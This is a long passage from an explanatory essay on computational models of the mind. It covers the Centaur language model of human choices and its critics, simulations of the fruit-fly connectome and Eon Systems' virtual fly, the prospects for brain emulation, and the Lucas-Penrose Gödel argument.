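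The team left Llama's 70 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output, unchanged and added a small set of new ones. For example, if one layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the method adds to that table the product of two thin tables, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000. Training then adjusts the 16,000 numbers in the thin tables instead of the million in the original. Over the whole model, there were 0.15% as many new parameters as old ones. Training adjusted the new parameters so that the model assigned a higher probability to the choices people actually made. One pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor.

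### How well Centaur predicts

The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. A model's score for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The team averaged these scores over all choices, and lower scores are better. Giving two keys equal probability scores 0.69, and giving the person's choice a probability of 1 scores 0.

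They then tried experiments that were increasingly different from those in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task, new structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the number of possible answers differs. Centaur's score in the first row is what a model would get by giving every actual choice a probability of about 64%. The specialised models' score corresponds to a probability of 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

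The second row comes from the "two-step task". In the usual version, people choose one of two spaceships, each of which normally flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. When they arrive, they ask one of two aliens for treasure, and the aliens' generosity slowly changes. Psych-101 includes this version, but the team tested Centaur on people who had played with magic carpets instead of spaceships. The third row comes from a gambling task with three options. Centaur's training data included such tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The last row comes from questions based on a law school admission test, and the team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data.

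They also tried six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur scored better than Llama in all six, but in one the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The specialised models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Each used a single set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices in the text. In the tests with a new story or structure, the specialised models also had to use parameters fitted to a different experiment. In the third row, a model of one gambling task transferred badly to another, scoring 0.98, which is hardly better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. But a psychologist studying the second task would normally adapt the model first.

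A harder test is to let Centaur play a whole experiment by itself, with its own choices fed back into the text. In one gambling task, it won 54.1 points on average and people won 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its runs repeated choices that had been rewarded, others took account of where each spaceship usually went, and others mixed the two, as people do. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Centaur predicts well but is not yet reliable enough for researchers to use in place of participants.

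### What the brain scans add

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal values with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and each brain region, they used two blocks of scans to find the combination of values that best matched the region's activity, then tested that combination on a third block. Centaur's values predicted brain activity better than Llama's, although Centaur's training included no brain scans.

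The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one people used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues point out that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this result. A model that predicts which key someone will press should also predict activity well in the region that moves the finger, however the model works. In a second comparison, with five people who read simple sentences, the extra training raised the correlation with brain activity by only 0.007, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

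*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that the match reflects the task, since anything that does the task must track much the same information. The scans are therefore some evidence that Centaur's internal values carry information the brain also carries, but only weak evidence that the two process it in the same way.

### Using Centaur to build a simpler model

The best argument for Centaur's usefulness is a case study in the same paper. People chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 90% for the first to 60% for the fourth. The original researchers had considered three strategies: weighting each expert by reliability, counting the positive ratings, and following the most reliable expert who preferred one product.

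Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. One of its suggestions was that people combine two of these strategies, counting the positive ratings and looking to the best expert only if there is a tie. The team turned this into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises adjustable parameters. The new model scored 181.7, better than the three original models but worse than Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better), so it evidently missed some of what was predictable in people's choices.

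To find out what the formal model was missing, the team looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions most outperformed the model's. In all ten, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. For example, experts 1 and 4 might like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. The formal model predicts that people will choose B, which has three positive ratings to A's two, but they choose A.

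The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies:

score = *σ* × (best-expert score) + (1 − *σ*) × (number of positive ratings)

The best-expert score adds 1 if the first expert likes the product, ½ for the second, ¼ for the third and ⅛ for the fourth. The number *σ* is between 0 and 1, and the modeller estimates it for each person. If it is 0.9, the example works out like this:

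| Product | Best-expert score | Positive ratings | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (experts 1 and 4) | 1.125 | 2 | 1.21 |
| B (experts 2, 3 and 4) | 0.875 | 3 | 1.09 |

The model now favours A. If expert 4 had disliked product A, its score would have been 1.00 and the model would have favoured B. A person with one fixed value of *σ* can therefore side with the best expert in one case and the majority in another.

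This model has two adjustable numbers for each person, *σ* and one for how random their choices are. Its AIC was 71.7. It fitted as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can understand it in a minute. Centaur was adequate for finding predictable choices that a theory had missed, even though nobody could read a strategy off its billions of parameters. The method usually requires a large new data set for each experiment. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so the method would not have been possible without Centaur.

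The closeness of the two AIC scores, 71.7 and 72.5, should be interpreted cautiously. The AIC adds two points for each adjustable parameter, so Centaur's score can't include a penalty for the millions of parameters it had already learned. The researchers also changed the small model after looking at people's responses, so a new experiment would be a better test of it. Still, the case study gives good reason to doubt that people weight each expert by reliability, which is the view the earlier analysis had favoured.

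### Smaller successors and a larger data set

A model that only has to show how predictable people are may not need to be as large as Centaur. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. With enough adjustable parameters added, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments.

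The smaller models did much worse in unfamiliar experiments. On eighteen experiments that were not in Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models beat the best of the study's language models that had no extra training. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate a "noise ceiling", the best that any model could do given how random people's choices are. A psychologist whose theory falls well short of the ceiling knows there is more to explain. Oh and Gobet trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

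Centaur itself seems to transfer better. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the original language model did, by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average (standard error 0.10).

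The 2026 paper also gives researchers reason to be cautious about using ordinary chatbots in place of people. Training language models to be helpful assistants consistently made them worse at predicting human choices. Adding facts about a person, such as age and nationality, hardly improved predictions of what that person would do.

### Superhuman memory

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) objects that nobody had tested Centaur severely. New people in a familiar experiment mostly behave like the people before them, so predicting their choices is a fairly easy test. Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur in conditions where a model of human behaviour should show a human limit.

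People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Centaur could recall up to 256, as O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, far too fast for a person. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur recalled lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and it either retained a whole list or forgot all of it. People more often forget only some of the items.

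Centaur can do this because the text it receives contains the entire list, and a language model can easily copy from that text. It had predicted people's answers well in an ordinary digit-span experiment, but the lists there were short, so its success could not show that it had anything like a human memory limit. Centaur also writes a reaction time of "1 ms" as it would write any other number, and the figure is unrelated to how long it took to produce the answer.

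These tests refute the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words. They do not cast doubt on its predictions for experiments like those in Psych-101. But a psychologist who wants to try out a new design before recruiting participants cannot assume that Centaur will predict the results well, because new designs are often meant to go beyond what anyone has tested.

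### Does Centaur take any notice of the task?

People have habits in experiments that a model can exploit without any information about the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left key eight times in a row will probably press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task from the text and found that Centaur still beat specialised models. When they removed people's earlier choices in other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models.

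Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports part of this. For two experiments, they also had Centaur predict each choice without the person's earlier ones, and it did only about as well as the specialised models. Much of Centaur's advantage in those experiments must therefore have come from patterns across a person's choices. Such patterns are real facts about people, but an experiment on how people judge risks is not usually meant to measure their tendency to press the same key again.

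At Zhejiang University, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text in three ways for the four tasks where Centaur had done best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened.
- They removed everything except the person's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which was to press J every time, whatever else the text contained.

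Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false instruction. When given only the choices, it beat them in two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also reported that its predictions were significantly better with the original text than with any of the changed versions, so it was making some use of the text they had removed.

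The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person did next, and the record showed that the person had not been pressing J every time. A human reader with the same record could sensibly have ignored the instruction too. The test with only the choices is stronger, because neither Centaur nor anyone else could have known what the choices were about.

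Oh and Gobet tried something similar with eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's improvement over guessing survived each change:

*R* = (ln *k* − *L*₂) / (ln *k* − *L*₁)

Here *k* is the number of options, *L*₁ is the model's score with the full text, and *L*₂ is its score with the changed text. With two options, if the score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, *R* is about 0.84, so the model has kept 84% of its improvement.

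| Text given to the model | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague words such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

Centaur's predictions were therefore little worse without the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but much worse when the model wasn't shown what people saw and what happened to them. On average, people's earlier choices alone were not enough to predict behaviour well, though they had been in some of the tasks Xie and Zhu examined.

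A model that had only lost information should do as well as guessing, which would give 0%. These models' figures were negative, so the unfamiliar wording probably distorted their predictions, and some of the loss may be due to the wording rather than the missing facts.

A second test avoids this problem, because it changes only the order of the text. In one experiment, people had picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order of earlier sets should not matter. When Oh and Gobet shuffled those sets, the smaller models' predictions hardly changed. In another experiment, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. This is good evidence that the smaller models respond to the structure of at least some tasks. It also makes it more likely that Centaur does, though Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur this way.

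### What accurate prediction shows about mechanism

Orr and colleagues, who include Christian Lebiere, one of the developers of ACT-R, make the more basic objection that Centaur proposes no mechanism for the mind. They call it a model of behaviour "sans cognition". ACT-R rules out some results in advance, so it would be evidence against the theory if people's memories of an event became steadily easier to retrieve as time passed, or if they remembered long lists better than short ones. But someone could train a language model on such results as easily as on real ones. And if Centaur had predicted badly, nobody would have known whether to blame the data, the training method or the network, and no theory of the mind would have been refuted.

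They also point out that Binz and colleagues did not compare Centaur with any model built in a cognitive architecture. Centaur outperformed specialised models, but that doesn't show how it would compare with the kind of theory Newell wanted.

Other scientists told The New York Times (2025) that their goal was to understand the mind, not to predict it. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but the hope is that researchers will use it to find one. Orr and colleagues deny that there is any path from Centaur to a unified theory. The case study does show a path from Centaur to a theory of one experiment, but repeating it for all 160 experiments could produce 160 small models, which is what Newell complained about.

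In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a program works as people do because it performs as they do. To show that a good fit is weak evidence for that conclusion, they gave five general-purpose language models a document about the rewards in the two-step task. The best scored 0.54 (lower is better), close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the specialised model's 0.61.

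This comparison is less damaging than it seems. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the scores by a different method from Binz's, and say the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. More seriously, when they removed information about the current round's reward from the document, the scores of the two models they rechecked rose to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as the score for guessing. People doing the task don't know the reward until they have chosen, so the good scores seem to have depended on information that no participant had.

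Models with different mechanisms can fit the same choices, as the diffusion model and its rivals did, so a good fit doesn't show that a model works as people do. Bowers made the same point to *Science* by noting that an analogue clock and a digital one can show the same time. Centaur's design doesn't rule out that it works as people do, either. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that people adjust their estimate of each option after every reward, while Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the task. But its internal values change as the text gets longer, and they could in principle hold running estimates of the same kind. Researchers would have to examine those values to find out whether they do.

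If a model accurately predicts how new people behave, their behaviour contains regularities, and any theory that predicts it much less well has missed some of them. This is worth knowing even if the model works nothing like a mind.

To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to interfere with it. Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that people who have to hold other things in memory during the two-step task plan less and rely more on repeating choices that were rewarded. A theory in which planning uses limited working memory explains this and predicts the same effect from other kinds of memory load. Centaur might also predict the change if its training data included enough people doing two things at once. But the extra load would not use up any limited memory in Centaur, so its prediction would not come from the same cause.

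## A simulated fly brain, used to predict the effect of interventions

Psychologists can interfere with a person's mind only crudely, for instance by making them hold extra digits in memory while they make a choice. Neuroscientists can switch a single type of neuron in a fruit fly on or off and watch what the fly does. They also have a model of the fly's brain that represents nearly every neuron individually, so they can make the same change in the model first and see whether it predicts the fly's behavior.

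### The wiring diagram of a fly

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. To make one, researchers cut a brain into thousands of thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does much of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

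Before that, modellers had to estimate the connections between neurons, for example from how close together two neurons lay. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes two whole-brain models built this way, which covered about 15% of the fly's neurons and had limited power to predict what particular neurons would do. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a more recent map that extends beyond the brain to a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons.

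A connectome shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Software can predict each neuron's transmitter, the chemical it uses to signal, from the images used to map the connectome. The images do not show how a neuron responds to the signals it receives, so a modeller has to supply that.

### From a wiring diagram to a running model

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest plausible rule for when a neuron fires, and applies it to all 127,400 neurons in an earlier version of the FlyWire map. Each neuron adds up its inputs, and the total leaks away over time. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

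1. Each neuron has a voltage, which drifts back to −52 millivolts (mV) if nothing disturbs it.
2. If the voltage passes −45 mV, the neuron fires a brief pulse called a spike. Its voltage returns to −52 mV, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.
3. The spike reaches the neurons it connects to 1.8 milliseconds later. Its strength is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses.
4. It pushes their voltage up if the sending neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. Neurons that use the transmitters GABA or glutamate count as inhibitory, and all others as excitatory.

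In symbols, if *v* is a neuron's voltage and *g* is the input it is receiving, then between spikes

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

with time in milliseconds. Suppose one excitatory neuron has 100 synapses onto another. A spike adds 27.5 mV to *g*, but *g* fades quickly, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV at most. That is short of the 7 mV needed to fire. If a second spike arrives five milliseconds after the first, the two together are enough.

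Nobody trained this model on behaviour. Most of its parameters came from earlier recordings and models of flies, and they are the same for every neuron. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 mV, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one motor neuron, MN9, at about 80% of its maximum rate. No neuron in the model fires until a researcher activates some of them. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the model is easy to run.

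### Predictions tested in living flies

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues used this response to set the model's one adjustable number, so the model's success in reproducing it was not a prediction. But sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, and in only 1 of 100 when they randomly shuffled those strengths. The response therefore depends on which connections are strong, not just on the total amount of wiring.

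To test the model, the researchers used it to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area would activate MN9. They then bred flies in which one type at a time carried a light-sensitive protein, so that a red light made those neurons fire.

| | Proboscis segment lifted | No lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no lift" would have scored 87%, though, because only 14 types lift the proboscis. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of those 14, with only one false alarm.

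In other tests, researchers switched neurons off instead of on. The model predicted that six types of neuron were needed for a fly to extend its proboscis to water, and for five of them, silencing the type did make flies respond less. The model also predicted that five other types were unnecessary, and it was right about four of them.

One prediction contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that certain taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry, help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar, but they still responded to strong sugar.

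The model also made a correct prediction about grooming. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons trigger a cleaning movement through a neuron called aBN1. Two groups of touch neurons connect to aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses, so someone reading the wiring diagram would probably expect both to activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would do so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the second group activated aBN1 too, but nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

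Of 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the test of 106 types, where "no" was usually the right answer, 84% agreed. Accuracy stayed at 85% or more when the researchers changed the adjustable number by 30% in either direction. The assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons mattered more. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the large test rose from 1% to 16%.

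These predictions are about causes, unlike Centaur's predictions of people's choices. A neuron silenced in the model corresponds to a neuron in the fly, and researchers can test that correspondence by silencing the real neuron and observing how the fly behaves.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out hormones, learning, and neuropeptides, which are slow chemical signals that can act on neurons far from where they are released. Its neurons all share the same properties, whatever their shape or type. It also has no internal state such as hunger or thirst, so it groups together being starved and being well fed, two states that lead to different behaviour. It therefore cannot predict when a fly will stop eating.

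Several of the model's wrong predictions can be traced to these gaps. Activating neurons called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but the model predicted that it would not. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly, activating Phantom reduces the second neuron's inhibition of the third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

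Another type of neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. The researchers suspected that Usnea neurons signal with neuropeptides. They reduced the activity of a gene that these neurons need to make neuropeptides, and this had the same effect as silencing the neurons.

A third gap is that the images did not show gap junctions, channels that connect some neurons directly and carry electrical signals between them. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this matters. The team took a different connectome, which covers the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, and simulated its 172,433 neurons with the settings of the 2024 model. In a fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump. In the simulation, it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump,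 because only 13 chemical synapses connect the two. Gap junctions also connect them in the animal, and the pathway worked once the team added an artificial connection to stand in for these.

They tested 15 pathways, and seven passed every criterion they had set beforehand. Sugar still activated MN9, and bitter tastes still suppressed it. Water did not activate MN9, although it had in the 2024 model. The cause could be a difference between the two flies or between the methods of counting synapses, so settings that work for one map may not work for another.

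### How far wiring fixes activity

Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each passes on half of what it receives. A signal of strength 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and soon dies out. If the wiring diagram stays the same but each neuron passes on 1.1 times what it receives, the signal grows until something stops it.

In 2025 the neuroscientists Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar gave pairs of artificial networks the same wiring but different properties for the individual neurons, and found that the wiring often did little to determine the networks' activity. Recordings from a small share of the neurons could be enough to remove the ambiguity. A connectome may therefore be much more informative when combined with recordings from some of the neurons, even if nobody can record the whole brain.

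Minnick and colleagues ran into the problem when modelling the fly's sense of smell. In their model, a loop of neurons kept itself active, so 68% of the cells in a region for learning about odours responded to either of two test odours, and 67% kept firing when there was no odour. In living flies, only 5% to 10% of those cells respond to an odour. The team weakened one class of synapse in the loop to 15% of its original strength, without changing any connections in the diagram, and the typical response fell to about 7%. They needed measurements from living flies to know that the model was wrong.

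Researchers can also estimate the properties of neurons that the wiring doesn't reveal by assuming what the circuit is for. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, keeping the measured connections and adjusting the neurons' unknown properties until the network could detect motion in films. The simulated neurons then responded much like the corresponding neurons in real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the model's predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments.

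This is good evidence that researchers can work out a lot about a circuit from its wiring and purpose together. The method requires them to state the circuit's task clearly, which is easier for a circuit that detects motion than for one whose role is unknown. The method also makes the result less of a copy of a brain. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the network is built from a standard template of the visual circuit and does not describe any particular fly.

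### Giving the brain a body: what the makers said

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a smaller claim. The team joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated fly body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the simulation activates sensory neurons in the brain model in response to events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae. A program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". To move the legs, the team used controllers that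 other researchers had trained to imitate real flies.

Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The team chose the links between neurons and movements partly by hand, and the model of vision shown in the video was "decorative", since it had little effect on what the fly did. They cautioned against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

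### What the critics said

The critics' main objection was that the virtual body produced most of the behaviour. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the brain into coordinated steps, and Eon's fly had none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the connectome and produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that even random signals can produce movement that looks like fly behaviour when they pass through a body that can already walk. It wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, instead of checking whether the virtual fly reaches its food.

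Another team showed that the worry was realistic. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers used a network based on a worm's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. After they trained the link between the two to imitate real flies, the body walked like one. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, a private adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

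Andregg replied that uploading comes in "different levels". The critics noted that, by that definition, the 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body. "Simulation" describes Eon's fly better. An emulation would have to copy the fly's internal workings closely enough that they would produce its behaviour, and the video could not show this.

### A body with a control experiment

Minnick and colleagues ran a better experiment, keeping the body the same and changing only the brain. They used their larger connectome, which includes the nerve cord, and didn't train any part of the link between brain and body. Their virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When they rewired the network at random, keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's movements from a slightly different starting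 direction, with its senses disconnected, it reached 2%.

The measured wiring contributed something that a script or a random network would not automatically supply, but less than the figure of 95% suggests. A hand-written rule decided which way the fly turned by comparing the odour on the left and right, and the network provided only a number for how strongly to approach or avoid the odour. When the researchers removed the region that produces this number, the fly found none of three sources in a simpler arena. When they then fixed the number at a constant positive value, the fly found all three every time.

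The team also gave the model a simple form of learning. A punishment signal weakened certain synapses while the fly was smelling an odour, and afterwards the fly turned away from that odour. In the original network, however, the fly also turned away from the odour when the punishment had come without it, because the overactive loop kept the cells firing all the time. The fly learned to connect the odour with the punishment only after the team had weakened the loop.

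### What copying a human brain would require

To emulate a brain, researchers need to map its wiring, record its activity and build a model that fits both. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data as the main obstacle, ahead of computers or algorithms, and notes that nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. It describes a faithful model as increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, perhaps within ten years and for a few hundred million dollars at most.

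A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about a million times as many. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that mapping a mouse's brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need 40,000 microscopes for five years and at least $14 trillion of checking. Most of that cost is human labour, so mapping a human brain would be practical only with software that traces neurons with very few mistakes.

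Running the model looks less daunting. At the speed of the 2024 fly model, a network a million times larger would take more than nine years to simulate one second on one processor thread. A million threads could in principle do it in five minutes, although human neurons also have more synapses each, which would add to the time. Recording is harder to scale up because researchers cannot open a person's skull and switch neurons on and off as they do with flies.

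The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some philosophers think brains are too complex to emulate even in principle, and whether an emulation would have a mind is a separate question.

Even a successful emulation would be a partial model. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation as a model that aims to match a brain "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". If that level is cells and synapses, two brains that differ only in the arrangement of molecules inside their cells count as the same. The model would miss any effect of those differences on behaviour, and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. A connectome also records one animal at one moment,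 so a fly that learned to avoid an odour the day after the scan would have different synapses from its copy.

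## Two attempted proofs that minds or organisms exceed computation

Better microscopes and software may one day make it practical to copy a human brain. Three authors have tried to prove that a copy running on a computer would still fall short of the original. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem in logic that mathematicians can do something no machine can. The biologist Robert Rosen argued from the way organisms maintain themselves that no living thing is a machine. Both arguments have serious gaps, but they deserve close attention because people often cite them as reasons to give up on computational models of the mind.

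### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to list everything that follows from them. The standard system for whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, has axioms such as *x* + *S*(*y*) = *S*(*x* + *y*), where *S*(*x*) is the number after *x*. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. Euclid's geometry has a complete set of axioms.

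In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel, then 25, proved that arithmetic has none. Whatever axioms mathematicians choose, as Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, some true statements will not follow from them. There are two theorems, and both apply to every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic:

- The system leaves some statement in its language neither proved nor disproved.
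- The system cannot prove that it is consistent.

Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also be about what a system can prove. He then built a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also confirm that this proof exists, which would disprove G and make the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

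### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that this result proves minds are not machines:

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system. The statements it can produce as true are the ones the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel statement, G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
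4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person.
5. This works for any machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

If the Lucas-Penrose argument is sound, the computational theory of mind is false (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

An engineer could add G to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel statement. The engineer could also program the machine to add its own Gödel statements forever. That program is still a definite rule, so the new machine would have a Gödel statement too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the engineer has to name one machine and stick to it, and the philosopher then looks for something it can't do.

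Alan Turing had already said that a person who beats one machine in this way has won only a "petty triumph", because another machine could have given the right answer. Lucas replied that anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, so one failure by that machine is enough to show that the two are different. He said his argument did not depend on people being cleverer than all machines put together.

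Another objection, which Lucas credits to Hilary Putnam, is that people are inconsistent machines. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including G. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when someone points them out, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. That seems a fair description of mathematicians, but it shows only that they try to be consistent.

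### How does anyone know that the system is consistent?

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. The system can prove that much about itself, as Chalmers (1995) notes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. A person does better than the system only if they also know that it is consistent.

Lucas saw the difficulty and argued that people can reasonably assert their own consistency, even without a formal proof. But trusting your own reasoning is different from knowing that a particular program is consistent. A program that described a mathematician's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. The mathematician could read a printout of it without knowing that it described them or whether it would ever produce a contradiction.

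Even much simpler systems can be hard to check for consistency. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, arithmetic can disprove it, so the enlarged system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote.

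*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Machines can therefore now help settle questions of consistency that people had been unable to settle. This proof and AI's solutions to other famous problems in 2026 do not refute Lucas, because he accepted that machines might outdo people in most respects, and the results do not show whether any single machine could prove everything a mind can.

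Anyone who assumes that people can always tell whether a formal system is consistent has already assumed that minds exceed machines. For any formal system, someone can write a program that searches for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. A person who could tell whether every such system is consistent could also tell whether every such program halts, and no program can do that.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew the natural conclusion in 1967: for all Gödel's theorem shows, a person may be a machine but be unable to find out which one. The logician Solomon Feferman was among the later critics who thought that Gödel's theorem could not carry the argument. Koellner describes a formal theory that makes Benacerraf's point exact. It is generous to Lucas, because it credits an idealised mind with knowing every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles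 in the observable universe. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which claims are compatible with the theory:

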